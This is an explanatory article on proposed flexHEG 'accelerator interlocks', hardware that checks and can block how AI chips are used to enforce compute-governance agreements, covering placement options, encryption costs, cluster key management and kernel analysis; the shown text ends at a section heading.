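# Accelerator interlocks: hardware that checks how an AI chip is used and blocks it when the check fails

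## What an accelerator interlock is and the hardware around it

An accelerator interlock is a component on the path by which data and instructions reach an AI chip. It can read this traffic and block it, so it can stop violations of rules about the chip's use before they happen. Accelerators are processors built for the parallel arithmetic of AI work, and most of those in use are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by Nvidia. The idea comes from a 2024 and 2025 proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), which is meant to let rival states and companies prove that they keep to agreed rules without revealing their code, data or models. It remains a proposal, with prototypes of some parts.

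Suppose two governments have agreed that no company may use more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) to train one model. A company's engineers send a GPU the next piece of work for a model that is already just below the limit. A small checking processor beside the GPU reads the record of operations that came with the model, adds the operations the new piece would need and gets a total above the limit. It withholds permission, and the job stops. The GPU is unharmed, and the engineers can give it other work at once. The figure is invented, but Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) described this kind of refusal in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, where the checking processor is called the guarantee processor. They also described licences that would let trusted owners exceed the default limit.

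### From the host to the cluster

The engineers in this example describe the model in a software framework such as PyTorch instead of writing machine instructions for the GPU. PyTorch runs on the host, the ordinary processor (CPU) that sends work to the accelerator. It converts the description into a compute graph, a record of the operations and how data flows between them, and spreads the work over many GPUs. Each GPU's share consists of kernels, programs that each do one limited task, such as a matrix multiplication. Nvidia's proprietary driver turns the kernels into machine instructions.

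The GPU keeps the model's weights and intermediate results in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside it. The connection to this memory carries the most traffic, about 3 terabytes a second on Nvidia's H100 according to Petrie and Aarne (2025) in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. NVLink, Nvidia's connection between neighbouring GPUs, carries 900 gigabytes a second on the same chip. Data for more distant machines first travels over PCIe, the standard connection inside a server, at 128 gigabytes a second. It then reaches a network interface controller (NIC), which connects the server to the data-centre network. A NIC can also use direct memory access (DMA) to read the GPU's memory without going through the host.

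Petrie and Aarne's main example of current practice is the NVL72, an Nvidia rack in which 72 Blackwell GPUs exchange data through NVLink switches. Each board carries two GPUs, a CPU and two NICs. The NICs connect to a backend network that joins racks into a cluster. A separate frontend network connects to the internet and to stored copies of the weights, and a third network is for monitoring the hardware. An interlock on one of these routes cannot directly observe the others, so what it can check depends largely on where it is placed.

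Large training runs need many such boards. Meta trained the biggest version of its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s. Each chip in a cluster of that size multiplies matrices, as it would in a small, permitted job, so its activity doesn't look unusual. Guarantee processors on thousands of chips therefore have to pool their counts to establish that the run in the example has reached its cap, and each needs proof that the counts it receives are genuine.

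### Hashes, signatures and trusted start-up

That proof relies on ordinary cryptography. A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a computer calculates from a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. If the record of operations includes a hash of the model's weights, the engineers cannot claim a small operation count for a large model.

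A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a secret key. The holder computes the signature with that key, anyone can check it with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone altered the message after it was signed. A guarantee processor would sign its count before passing it to the next one.

Firmware is the low-level code that runs a device, and a single accelerator has several components with their own firmware. The rules that a flexHEG device applies would also be firmware, so anyone who can replace that firmware can replace the rules.

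Secure boot is the usual protection against this. When the device starts, it checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid. A companion feature, rollback protection, also blocks out-of-date versions. Neither reliably stops an attacker who has physical possession of the hardware. According to Petrie and Aarne, the most common attack disturbs the supply voltage at the exact moment of the signature check, so that unauthorised firmware passes.

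Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about its identity and the software loaded on it. Every H100, for example, holds its own key pair and can sign a report on its configuration. A user can compare the report with reference values that Nvidia supplies.

Confidential computing combines these techniques to protect a job from the machine it runs on. Code and data stay encrypted until they enter a protected area, where the machine owner's other software cannot read them. Nvidia released an early version for the H100 in 2023, and its current documentation covers Nvidia CPUs as well as GPUs.

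Petrie and colleagues (2024) called flexHEG an improved and extended form of confidential computing, but the two have rather different purposes. Confidential computing shields a customer from the owner of the machine, whereas an interlock can restrain both customer and owner for the benefit of outsiders who may trust neither. Those outsiders need to be able to examine the mechanism. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), who set out to reconstruct how Nvidia's confidential computing works, describe it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. That makes it a poor basis for a treaty between rivals, which is why flexHEG would use a small separate processor with a public design.

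### How the definition widened

The original concept came from David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. He imagined a chip that would apply internationally agreed rules by itself, with bug-free software and hardware that no one could physically break into. No authority would then need reports from the chip or need to know its location.

The interlock was first defined narrowly in this scheme. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo of August 2024, describes it as a mechanism that executable instructions must pass through, under the guarantee processor (then called the "compliance processor"), before they load into the main chip. The memo lists the interlock, along with performance counters and a protected clock, as a source of information for the compliance check. The report by Petrie and colleagues dated 23 August 2024 makes explicit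 that the interlock also holds back any instruction the processor has not marked as permitted.

Modest funding followed with the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), a call for research proposals with an estimated $1 million to $4 million to distribute. It kept the narrow sense of "interlock" and asked for a guarantee that all executable instructions take this route. The fund placed most of the components it wanted to develop at technology readiness levels 2 to 4, roughly between a concept on paper and a laboratory test.

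Dalrymple (2025), in the February talk *flexHEG*, still held that engineers can write software without exploitable bugs, and cited a US defence research programme of 2013 to 2017 as evidence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote and which appeared that April, was more cautious. It judged key parts of the original vision probably infeasible, at least in early versions, because a chip cannot observe malicious intent and nobody could justify such complete trust in a technology before it had seen wide use. It therefore treated enforcement as one option among several. An owner might, for example, use the same hardware only to prove a claim about past work. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, a later proposal from the think tank IFP, likewise describes a processor that verifies claims and optionally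 enforces them.

Petrie and Aarne's technical report, published in the same month, redefined "interlock" as any flexHEG component on the main data path, whether it handles kernels, batches of training data or results from another GPU. They had two reasons. First, rules about large training runs depend on knowing how data moves between chips. Second, a component that monitors this traffic can treat the accelerator as a black box, so the accelerator's designer has less need to explain or vouch for its internals.

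Under the memo's definition, no instruction reaches the chip unchecked, but the wider sense of the term does not guarantee this. The version that Petrie and Aarne recommend developing first puts the interlock in the NIC, and the host's kernels can reach a GPU on the same board without crossing the NIC. In their plan, the host or the accelerator declares each operation as it happens, and the NIC reads samples of memory and recomputes them to check the declarations. Such an interlock controls what the GPU exchanges with the cluster, but that alone does not control what the GPU computes.

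### The three parts of the design

An interlock-based design divides the work among an interlock, a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The interlock reads the accelerator's traffic and can block it. It can also encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure. Because the guarantee processor manages the key exchange, two accelerators can share readable data only if their guarantee processors have set up the connection, which makes it possible to tell reliably which chips are working together. The drawback is that everything the accelerator sends or receives on that route must pass through the interlock, so the interlock has to keep up with the traffic, and engineers may have to upgrade it whenever accelerators get faster.

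The guarantee processor gathers the measurements, runs the check and either allows use to continue or has the interlock block it. It can also sign a certificate that a check has passed, which the owner can show to a regulator or a rival without revealing anything else about the job. The processor is far smaller and simpler than an accelerator, so its makers could publish the whole design without giving away trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne would still like it to be fast enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip, so that it can spot-check the accelerator's arithmetic. It also needs a reliable clock for rules that expire or limit use over time.

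A public design does not prove that the factory followed it. Inspectors could scan randomly chosen processors and compare them with the drawings. Manufacturers could also fit three processors from different suppliers, which would run the same instructions and settle any disagreement by majority vote, although Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that each extra supplier adds another opportunity for sabotage. Petrie and colleagues warned in 2024 that using a separate chip also creates a smuggling risk. A smuggler who intercepts accelerators before the factory adds the guarantee processor gets unrestricted chips, unless each accelerator runs only with the processor paired to it.

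A secure enclosure surrounds both. This casing either shows afterwards that someone has opened it or reacts at once, for instance by erasing the secret keys or permanently disabling the accelerator. Permanent disabling is a response to tampering, whereas a failed rule check, as in the example of the training cap, only blocks the accelerator without damaging it, and work can resume once the check passes. In the 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper circuit entirely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the circuit remotely.

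Sealing hardware in a casing makes it harder to repair, and accelerators need many repairs. Meta's Llama 3 training run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. If technicians have to open enclosures that often, an attacker can pass off tampering as maintenance.

### Monitors, attestation and location checks

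Other mechanisms do part of what an interlock does, and discussions of chip governance sometimes confuse them with interlocks. Asking what each one observes and whether it can stop anything helps tell them apart.

A passive monitor observes a chip's activity without being on the data path, so it can't block anything. One existing flexHEG prototype measures a chip's power draw at high resolution. The readings can give some indication of the type of work and are hard to falsify without altering the hardware. Even if a power meter had detected the forbidden job in the example, the job would have run to the end, and its readings could only have been used as evidence in a later dispute. However, a power meter is easier to add to existing machines and doesn't slow down traffic.

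Attestation shows which device is running and what software it loaded. According to Petrie and Aarne, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are using it to develop signed records of how a developer trained a model. But nothing obliges the developer to use the recorded software, so someone who wants to train in secret can start the machine with other code and not request a signature. Attestation constrains developers only when something else depends on it, for example when firmware needs a regularly renewed licence and a regulator grants licences only if the signed records are satisfactory.

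Location verification establishes roughly where a chip is. The 2024 memo mentions timing how long signals take to arrive from satellites, and the 2025 overview describes chips confirming that they are near trusted landmarks. This helps against smuggling but doesn't show what the chip computes, so a GPU in an approved location can still run a forbidden job. Verification alone also doesn't block anything. Petrie and colleagues use a separate term, location restriction, for a rule that prevents a chip from operating until it has confirmed its position.

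### Covert and overt adversaries

How strong these protections must be depends on who might attack them. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to go undetected, from overt ones, who do not care if they are detected.

Companies under domestic regulation are the first sort. Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen as a precedent, where dozens of employees helped make technical changes that let cars pass emissions tests they should have failed. A company also has to worry about whistleblowers, which limits how many people it can involve. A state that secretly cheats on a treaty can assign hundreds of specialists to the task. It may even have helped design the hardware, which would have given it the chance to leave a weak spot, such as an enclosure that fails against one particular laser attack.

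Verification needs protection only against covert adversaries, because its purpose is to provide evidence. If a state openly removes the guarantee processors, the other parties know that the agreement no longer holds and can respond. A casing that reliably shows tampering is therefore enough, provided that inspectors check it.

Enforcement has to ensure that the chips will not run the forbidden job, whatever their owner later decides. A seal can't ensure this, because the chips still work after it is broken. Petrie and Aarne therefore require an enclosure that disables the accelerator before an attacker can reach the checking logic or the keys. They also assume a much larger attack. A government that is no longer trying to hide could assign thousands of experts to look for flaws, and one flaw in the guarantee logic might unlock its entire stock of chips.

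Physical attacks scale less easily. Frontier training takes tens of thousands of accelerators, so the Survival and Flourishing Fund argued that a defence can succeed even if a determined state occasionally defeats it, as long as breaking into each chip takes costly work that often fails. This argument holds for training caps, where one unlocked GPU is of little use, but not for the theft of model weights, where opening a single device may be enough. The argument also depends on the cost of breaking into each device, which nobody has published. Petrie and Aarne think that national attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures now available, and they find the cost per device difficult to estimate.

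## Where an interlock can sit and what it can see from there

The closer an interlock sits to the accelerator's arithmetic, the more of a job passes through it. A closer interlock is also harder to build, to inspect from outside and to add to existing machines. Petrie and Aarne discuss six places for the checking hardware, but two are off the data path and so aren't strictly interlocks. The table's entries on what each position can stop follow from the traffic that crosses it, and the times are counted from the start of serious development.

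| Position | What it can observe | What it can stop | Who has to cooperate | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the accelerator die | Instructions, memory access, internal state | Any instruction or transfer | Accelerator designer | 3.7 to 7.9 years |
| Chiplet beside the die | Traffic on the links that run through it | Traffic on those links | Accelerator designer | 3.7 to 7.9 years |
| Inside HBM | Weights and intermediate results | Reading and writing of memory | Memory makers and accelerator designer | Only with new types of memory |
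| NIC | Traffic to other racks, and memory through DMA | Exchange with the rest of the cluster | NIC maker and data-centre operator | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy |
| Plug-in PCIe device | Memory through DMA | Nothing directly | Operator, and Nvidia if confidential computing is on | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy |
| Server's management module | Power draw, and possibly memory through DMA | Nothing on the data path | Operator | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy |

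### Inside the accelerator package

A checker on the die would have the best access. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small programmable processors each, and some of them run a management unit that can reach everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. To falsify such a processor's measurements, an attacker has to alter signals inside the chip, which probably takes specialised equipment such as a focused ion beam. Unrestricted chips are also harder to smuggle, because the factory makes the accelerator and the checker in one piece.

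The main drawback of putting the interlock inside the accelerator is that it is harder to trust. Petrie and colleagues argued in 2024 that a separate chip with unambiguous access to the communication channels is probably easier to audit than a processor inside a closed-source accelerator, especially for parties who know little about the accelerator's design or supply chain. A separate chip also disrupts the accelerator's design less and can be reused with other accelerator models. As a compromise, Petrie and Aarne suggest a self-contained block on the die with a published design. A rival state could then study the block, but it would still have to trust the unpublished circuits that supply the block's data.

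Nvidia could avoid new silicon by loading the checking logic onto the existing processors as firmware. That would be much quicker, but auditors would have to confirm how the firmware behaves on a chip whose design is secret.

A chiplet is a separate piece of silicon in the same package as the die. If it sits between the die and the memory on an H100, it has to handle about 3 terabytes of data a second. Designers also have little room for it there, because the layout affects how quickly the accelerator can reach its memory.

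A checker could also be built into the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). All leading accelerators use HBM, which is difficult to manufacture but simpler than most other components, so the checker could be adapted to different types of accelerator fairly easily. It would have direct access to the model's weights and could copy them or repeat a sample of the accelerator's calculations. Current HBM has little or no programmable computing power, but in April 2025 Samsung and SK Hynix were trying to add some to improve efficiency, and a checker could use it.

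### Parts that an operator can replace

Petrie and Aarne chose the NIC for a first version because it is on the data path and can be replaced. A modern NIC such as Nvidia's ConnectX-8 handles up to 100 gigabytes a second, encrypts data as it passes and has programmable processors. Amazon already fits its own NICs in its NVL72 racks. Its Nitro system also uses NICs as a security boundary, moving sensitive operations onto them to keep customers' virtual machines apart. Petrie and colleagues reported in their 2025 overview that Amazon was working on custom NICs that would encrypt all traffic between servers.

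Amazon does this to protect its customers, and it controls the hardware. An interlock would need similar hardware to apply rules the operator may not like. The large cloud companies have already invested in their own network-management protocols and equipment. Petrie and Aarne think the companies could replace these with a flexHEG version, but at considerable cost.

A plug-in PCIe device would be less disruptive. Each tray in an NVL72 rack has eight slots for drives, and some may be free. Nvidia lets third-party devices read HBM by DMA, so a checker in one of these slots could inspect the memory directly. But the readings pass through several components on the way to the checker, and a sophisticated attacker might replace them with false ones. In April 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing also blocked DMA from third-party devices, so an operator would have had to choose between confidential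 computing and the checker. Petrie and Aarne thought Nvidia might have to lift the block anyway to make confidential computing efficient across several machines.

The management module is a small computer that monitors and controls the server. In the standard design that the NVL72 largely follows, it is a plug-in card, so an operator can swap it without replacing the motherboard. It already receives power readings, and the accelerator's speed depends on it less than on the NIC. But its readings are easier to falsify than those of a component on the data path.

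Neither the PCIe device nor the management module can block an instruction, so both are better suited to verification than to enforcement.

Checking hardware can also sit further from the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) describes network taps, devices that intercept the traffic between chips or servers so that both parties can compare it with the declared use. Operators could retrofit them, but the volume of data strains storage, and encryption makes the traffic hard to check. An interlock that manages the encryption keys doesn't have the encryption problem. Ruiloba Portilla adds that the strongest taps would require a redesign of proprietary hardware next to the chip, which removes much of the advantage of a retrofit.

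### The blind spot of a NIC interlock

Suppose the engineers in the earlier example use an NVL72 rack with interlocks only in its backend NICs. The host's kernels bypass these NICs, and so do the results that each GPU exchanges with the other 71 over NVLink. Only data sent to another rack passes through an interlock. A job that fits in one rack could therefore run without sending any data through an interlock, since its training data can arrive over the separate frontend network.

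This blind spot matters much less for a cap on the largest training runs than for rules about smaller jobs, such as adapting or running a finished model, because one rack may be enough for those. A rack of 72 chips running constantly at the H100's peak rate of 1.98 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second would take about 22 years to perform 10^26 operations. Blackwell chips are faster, but even at five times that rate the rack would need more than four years. A developer who wants to finish sooner has to connect racks.

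A cheater might also connect racks by a route that avoids the NICs. One threat Petrie and Aarne consider is a bridge device that secretly joins supposedly separate clusters. The interlock can't detect traffic on such a bridge, so the enclosure and physical inspections have to rule out bridges.

Checking the host's declarations against memory samples reduces the blind spot but isn't fully reliable. The inspected party owns the host, and the NIC's DMA readings carry the same risk of being falsified as a plug-in device's. Petrie and Aarne leave open how hard it would be for an attacker who can falsify memory readings but not network traffic to fake a consistent record. They also don't know whether moving the checker to the HBM or the accelerator chip would significantly improve the defence.

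### What it costs to encrypt the traffic

Two interlocks can rely on each other's data only if nobody can alter it in transit. How much traffic needs encryption depends on what the enclosure surrounds. If each accelerator has its own enclosure, NVLink traffic leaves the protected space and needs encryption. If one enclosure surrounds a whole rack, NVLink traffic stays inside and only the connections to other racks need encryption.

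The usual method is AES-GCM, which hides the data and also reveals any change to it. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost for an H100 by counting operations. The AES cipher processes all data in 14 rounds of about four operations each, or roughly 50 operations per byte. Authentication, the part that reveals changes, takes about half as many again, which brings the total to 75. Dividing by the chip's own capacity gives the relative size of the task:

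share of capacity = bandwidth in bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15)

| Traffic | Bandwidth | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 3 terabytes a second | about 11 percent |
| NVLink | 900 gigabytes a second | about 3 percent |
| PCIe | 128 gigabytes a second | about 0.5 percent |

Their printed formula for PCIe mistakenly uses the HBM bandwidth, but their result of 0.5 percent is correct for 128 gigabytes a second. In their 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues also estimated about 3 percent for NVLink, although they assumed 60 operations per byte and left out authentication. These are order-of-magnitude figures, so their agreement doesn't show that they are precise.

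Dedicated circuits would probably do the encryption, so the shares are a rough guide to the extra energy and board space it would need. Petrie and Aarne guess that extra cost becomes a significant burden at 1 to 2 percent in typical circumstances, 5 percent if regulation requires the hardware, and 20 percent if there is high-level support. If the shares are at all comparable to these cost thresholds, encrypting PCIe traffic would be acceptable to almost anyone, encrypting NVLink would need a legal requirement, and encrypting HBM would need strong political backing.

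Delay is a smaller problem than volume because AES-GCM can do most of the encryption work before the data arrives. It then combines the result with the data in one quick step, and the authentication code follows separately. Each message must use a new number, called a nonce, because reusing one even once could let an attacker work out the secret key.

NICs often have encryption circuits already, which is another reason to start there. The H100 can also encrypt PCIe traffic, with some added delay. As of April 2025, Nvidia had suggested that Blackwell might be able to encrypt NVLink traffic but had not published details. A simpler interlock could leave encryption to existing hardware and only read the data from a buffer, a small store that holds it briefly in transit.

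### How chips form an encrypted cluster

Encryption also lets the guarantee processors control which chips work together. Petrie and Aarne describe a procedure they call encrypted cluster formation. It uses slow public-key cryptography to set up the connections, then encrypts the fast traffic with a session key, a temporary secret shared by sender and recipients.

1. The developer declares which devices may send data to which, with a unique identifier for each device.
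2. Each guarantee processor reads this plan and lists the devices to which it has to send data.
3. It obtains their public keys. In one version it asks an outside authority, which approves the connections, may limit their bandwidth or duration, and returns the keys with a certificate. In the other version it looks up the keys in a table on the device.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts its outgoing data.
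5. It encrypts copies of the session key with the public keys of the approved recipients and sends them.
6. Each recipient decrypts the session keys that it receives and can check whether it has approval to communicate with their senders.
7. It loads the approved keys into the circuit that decrypts its incoming data.

The guarantee processors hand out the session keys, so they can identify which chips are able to exchange data, and in which direction, without examining the model. They can also limit these connections. If an agreement allowed 1,000 accelerators in one cluster, the processors would not issue session keys to the 1,001st. Withholding keys is also one way to block a job already running.

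This control covers only the links that the interlocks encrypt. If only the NICs have interlocks, the procedure governs connections between racks, but GPUs inside a rack still communicate over NVLink without a session key.

The choice in step 3 has political consequences. If every device has to query an authority, that authority could refuse the request, and it learns about each cluster before work begins, which Petrie and Aarne consider a useful level of transparency for international coordination. A table stored on the device works without outside contact, so it suits data centres with no internet connection. The manufacturer would normally compile the table, as Nvidia already does for offline attestation. For a treaty, Petrie and Aarne propose that each party monitoring the production of flexHEG hardware publish its own table, so that third parties can look for discrepancies.

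The procedure uses one session key per sender because AI jobs often send the same data to many chips. If all 16,000 chips in a cluster like the one used for Llama 3 communicated directly, they would need 16,000 session keys, compared with about 128 million if each pair had its own key. Each chip would still have to encrypt its key for the other 15,999, but Petrie and Aarne note that a central service could reduce this work.

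When keys are shared this way, an attacker who breaks into one device obtains the session keys of every device that sends to it, and can read their messages or forge new ones in their name. To limit forgery, a sender could occasionally sign a hash of its earlier messages with its private key. Recipients could then detect forged messages, provided the procedure can handle lost packets.

Some network switches do part of the calculation themselves, for example by adding up results from several GPUs as the data passes through. They can't do this with data they can't decrypt, so they would have to become flexHEG devices too, with their own keys and physical protection.

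### Checking only a sample

If an interlock isn't fast enough to encrypt everything, it can authenticate a random sample of the traffic. In Petrie and Aarne's version, two devices first use public-key cryptography to share a secret key and a random seed. The seed determines which blocks of data the sender authenticates. For instance, the sender might draw a random number between 0 and 200, skip that many blocks, authenticate the next one and draw again. That way it authenticates about one block in a hundred, which reduces the work for NVLink from about 3 percent of the chip's capacity to about 0.03 percent.

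Every block carries what looks like a valid signature, but most are meaningless, so an attacker can't tell which blocks are safe to alter. The recipient checks only some of the genuine signatures, which saves more work and prevents an attacker from using a spare flexHEG device to find out which changes go unnoticed. To prevent the same kind of testing, the device should wait for an irregular delay before slowing down when it finds a discrepancy. The encryption circuit has to run constantly, because its activity could otherwise reveal which blocks it authenticates.

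Random checks work better when an attacker has to alter more blocks. If recipients check one block in a hundred at random, a single altered block escapes detection 99 percent of the time, but the chance that 500 altered blocks all escape is below 1 percent. Sampling is therefore fairly good at catching someone who feeds in large amounts of data from undeclared machines, but poor at catching a single false operation count. Petrie and Aarne suggest marking important messages, such as those carrying operation counts, so that devices always authenticate them.

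The data also remains readable to anyone who can tap the cable, so sampling doesn't help prevent weight theft or control who may join a cluster. Petrie and colleagues warned in 2024 that security based on random challenges is probably more complex and more open to unexpected attacks. Sampling is better treated as a fallback for links that are too fast to encrypt.

### Deployment times and prototypes

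Petrie and Aarne estimate that hardware built into the accelerator would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unprotected chips in frontier development. They guess roughly that manufacturers would need 1 to 4 years to change all leading designs, and they add 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to lose their importance, based on data from the research institute Epoch AI. The second figure assumes that the total stock of computing power keeps growing at its recent pace, which is a factor of about 2.3 a year for Nvidia chips, and older chips would stay relevant for longer if growth slowed.

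If a manufacturer started serious work on integrated hardware in late 2026, it would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. Integrated hardware can therefore no longer meet Petrie and Aarne's target of large-scale deployment by 2027. They chose that date because they expected huge investments in data centres between 2025 and 2030 and thought that later AI development might still use those buildings and chips.

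Retrofitted parts or a firmware update could be ready in 2 to 4 years if they are easy to integrate with current hardware and workloads. Petrie and Aarne call the ease of integration the main uncertainty. If it is difficult, everyone has to wait for the accelerator designers. Their plan for an outside research effort costs $10 million to $100 million, and its separate tasks take roughly 50 to 90 person-years in total, not counting the work of combining the results. The plan still needs cooperation from data centre operators, more so for the NIC than for a peripheral part such as the management module.

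Prototypes have progressed more slowly than the first proposals assumed. The August 2024 memo predicted "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025, given a concerted research effort, and set a goal of at least technology readiness level 7 for every component by the end of that effort. Petrie and colleagues reported that same month that work had begun on a demonstration device made of off-the-shelf components, with open hardware and software. It would cost less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. They intended the device as a starting point for other researchers and did not expect it to meet all the security requirements.

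The prototype that measures power draw existed by April 2025, but it isn't an interlock. IFP later still described a mature prototype as a goal, and proposed a three-year programme of about $30 million to produce one. IFP's target was readiness level 5 or 6, a demonstration in realistic conditions, lower than the memo's target. It is unclear whether anyone had built an interlock on the data path of a data-centre accelerator by late 2026.

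## What the instructions sent to the chip reveal

An interlock in the NIC misses the kernels that the host sends to a GPU on the same board. To read them, a checker has to sit on the link between host and GPU, or inside the GPU where commands arrive. There it can read a job's commands and block a forbidden job before it uses any computing power. But it is hard to recognise a forbidden job from its commands, which consist of machine code, addresses and numbers.

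### What passes between host and GPU

Volos, Vaswani and Bruno (2018), in *Graviton*, describe this traffic for Nvidia GPUs. A software library on the host turns an application's requests into groups of commands and leaves them in a buffer. The GPU's command processor, a small unit through which all work enters the chip, fetches each group and forwards it to the circuits that carry it out. For a single matrix multiplication, a checker on this route would receive roughly the following:

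1. copy commands that load the kernel's machine code into the GPU's memory
2. copy commands for the two input matrices, each with a source and a destination address
3. a launch command with the address of the code, the number of threads (parallel copies of the program) and the arguments, which here are the addresses and dimensions of the matrices
4. a copy command that returns the result to the host

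The matrix dimensions give the amount of work. If a kernel multiplies a 1,000 by 10,000 matrix by a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix, the result has 10^7 entries. Each entry takes about 10,000 multiplications and as many additions, so the total is about 2 × 10^11 FLOP. The memory addresses show which operations depend on each other. If the next kernel reads the memory where this one wrote its result, it uses that result.

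But the launch command contains only the address of the code. To confirm that the kernel multiplies matrices, the checker has to keep the machine code from the first step, analyse it and make sure nothing has overwritten it since. Otherwise an engineer could load a harmless kernel, replace it in memory and launch the replacement from the same address.

### Graviton: control over memory

Graviton, a design for confidential computing on GPUs, protects a customer's job from whoever controls the host. Normally the GPU's driver, which runs on the host, controls which pages of GPU memory each program may use and writes the page tables. A compromised driver can therefore give one customer's pages to another. Volos and colleagues still let the driver choose where data goes, but they route every change to the page tables through the command processor, which records the owner of each page. The command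 processor blocks any attempt to map a page to a second customer, wipes pages before reuse and normally releases them only with a code computed from the customer's secret key. Launch and copy commands are encrypted and numbered, so nobody can alter, drop or reorder them unnoticed.

An interlock could refuse commands at the same point, but it would also have to inspect the customer's job, so the guarantee processor would need a copy of the key to read the commands. Graviton also doesn't restrict the instructions in a kernel. It controls which memory a job can reach, so a training run above an agreed cap would pass as long as it stayed within its own memory.

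Volos and colleagues report overheads of 17 percent for training an image classifier, 26 percent for pricing options and 33 percent for training a network on handwritten digits. They emulated the new commands in host software because their GPUs' command processors were not programmable. For the 17 percent figure, they also assumed a dedicated decryption circuit that cuts the time to decrypt a launch from 3 microseconds to about 30 nanoseconds. Without this circuit, training the classifier took 53 percent longer than normal. Most of the overhead comes from encryption, so an interlock that read unencrypted commands would add less overhead, but anyone with access to the link could alter the commands.

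The design relies on the GPU's firmware and everything inside its package, including the memory, which is very hard to tap there. It also covers only one GPU. Volos and colleagues left communication between several GPUs to future work, but a cap on large training runs depends on it.

### Honeycomb: analysis of the code

*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) analyses the kernel itself. Its validator takes the machine code and a list of conditions on the arguments. For each memory access, it works out a formula for the address and finds the largest and smallest possible values.

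Their example is a kernel that fills a stretch of memory with one value. Thread number *t* writes four bytes at the start address plus 4*t*. The conditions allow at most 128 blocks of 256 threads, or 32,768 threads, so the kernel can write to at most 131,072 bytes. If the start address is at least 131,072 bytes below the end of the permitted region, every run is safe. The validator does this analysis once, when the application loads the kernel. At each launch, a separate monitor checks the actual arguments against the conditions and refuses the launch if they don't match.

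If a kernel passes validation, it reads no uninitialised values, stays within its permitted memory and jumps only to valid instructions in its own code. The validator does not check what the calculation is for, so kernels from a forbidden training run can pass.

Neural networks suit this method because most of their kernels access memory in regular patterns. Mai and colleagues needed no extra checks for an image classifier or for the language model BERT. Training a small GPT model required 44 checks during execution, in sorting kernels that account for less than 0.02 percent of the running time. Those kernels look up an address in memory and then write to it, so the validator cannot calculate the range of addresses beforehand.

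The validator took 162 milliseconds to analyse all the kernels for the GPT training job. Each kernel launch then took about 8 microseconds longer. Overall, BERT ran 2 percent slower and the GPT job ran no slower. Of the 23 applications, an image-processing program slowed the most, taking 27 percent longer.

Honeycomb requires users to trust about 83,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.5 million for the Linux kernel with AMD's driver. They must also trust the GPU, its memory and the protected mode of the host's processor. Mai and colleagues found no public specification of how their AMD GPU should start up, so they recorded a normal start and used it as the reference. That reference would not help a treaty inspector who suspects that something is already hidden in the normal start.

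To enforce a training cap, the validator would also need a formula for the number of operations in a kernel, such as 2 × *m* × *n* × *k* for multiplying an *m* × *k* matrix by a *k* × *n* matrix. Honeycomb does not produce such a formula, but deriving one should be possible for regular kernels, because the number of passes through a loop depends on the same arguments as the addresses. The interlock could then calculate the number of operations in each launch and refuse any kernel without a formula.

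### Declaring the job as a compute graph

Approving kernels one at a time does not show what computation they perform together. Petrie and Aarne therefore want developers to declare the compute graph, in which each entry is an operation on blocks of memory or a transfer between chips. In a static declaration, the developer describes the whole job in advance. The guarantee processor can analyse the job and refuse it before it starts, and once the job is running only has to confirm that it follows the description. In a dynamic declaration, the host or the accelerator declares each operation as it happens, and the guarantee processor examines the record from time to time. Both kinds of declaration need a separate check that the declared operations took place.

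Take one layer of a neural network with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs. Its weight matrix *W* holds 10^8 weights, and *X* holds a batch of 1,000 tokens (pieces of text in numerical form). Leaving out minor operations, one training step looks like this:

| Step | Operation | Writes to | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | *X* × *W* | output *Y* | 2 × 10^11 |
| Backward pass, for the weights | transposed *X* × *E* | gradient *G* | 2 × 10^11 |
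| Backward pass, for the inputs | *E* × transposed *W* | error for the previous layer | 2 × 10^11 |
| Weight update | *W* − step size × *G* | *W* | 2 × 10^8 |

*E* is the error signal from the next layer, and *G* gives the direction in which each weight should change. Transposing a matrix swaps its rows and columns.

The guarantee processor can calculate an operation cap from this graph by adding up the last column, which gives about 6 × 10^11 FLOP. It can also detect that the job is training a model, because the last operation overwrites the weights that the first one reads. A job that only runs a finished model has the first row but never writes to *W*.

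A developer could hide the training by sending *G* to the host, updating the weights there and copying the new *W* back. The graph would then contain three multiplications and two transfers but no update. To catch this, a rule against training would have to treat any replacement of the weights from outside as suspect, even when the developer is just loading another model. Petrie and Aarne expect counting operations to be fairly straightforward once the graph exists. They class detecting gradient descent, the training method in this example, as a later and higher-level task.

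An interlock cannot detect from the graph whether a training run violates a ban on certain material, such as virology papers. Whether the text is about viruses or cooking, *X* is a block of 10 million numbers and the four operations are the same.

### Why mixture-of-experts models defeat a fixed graph

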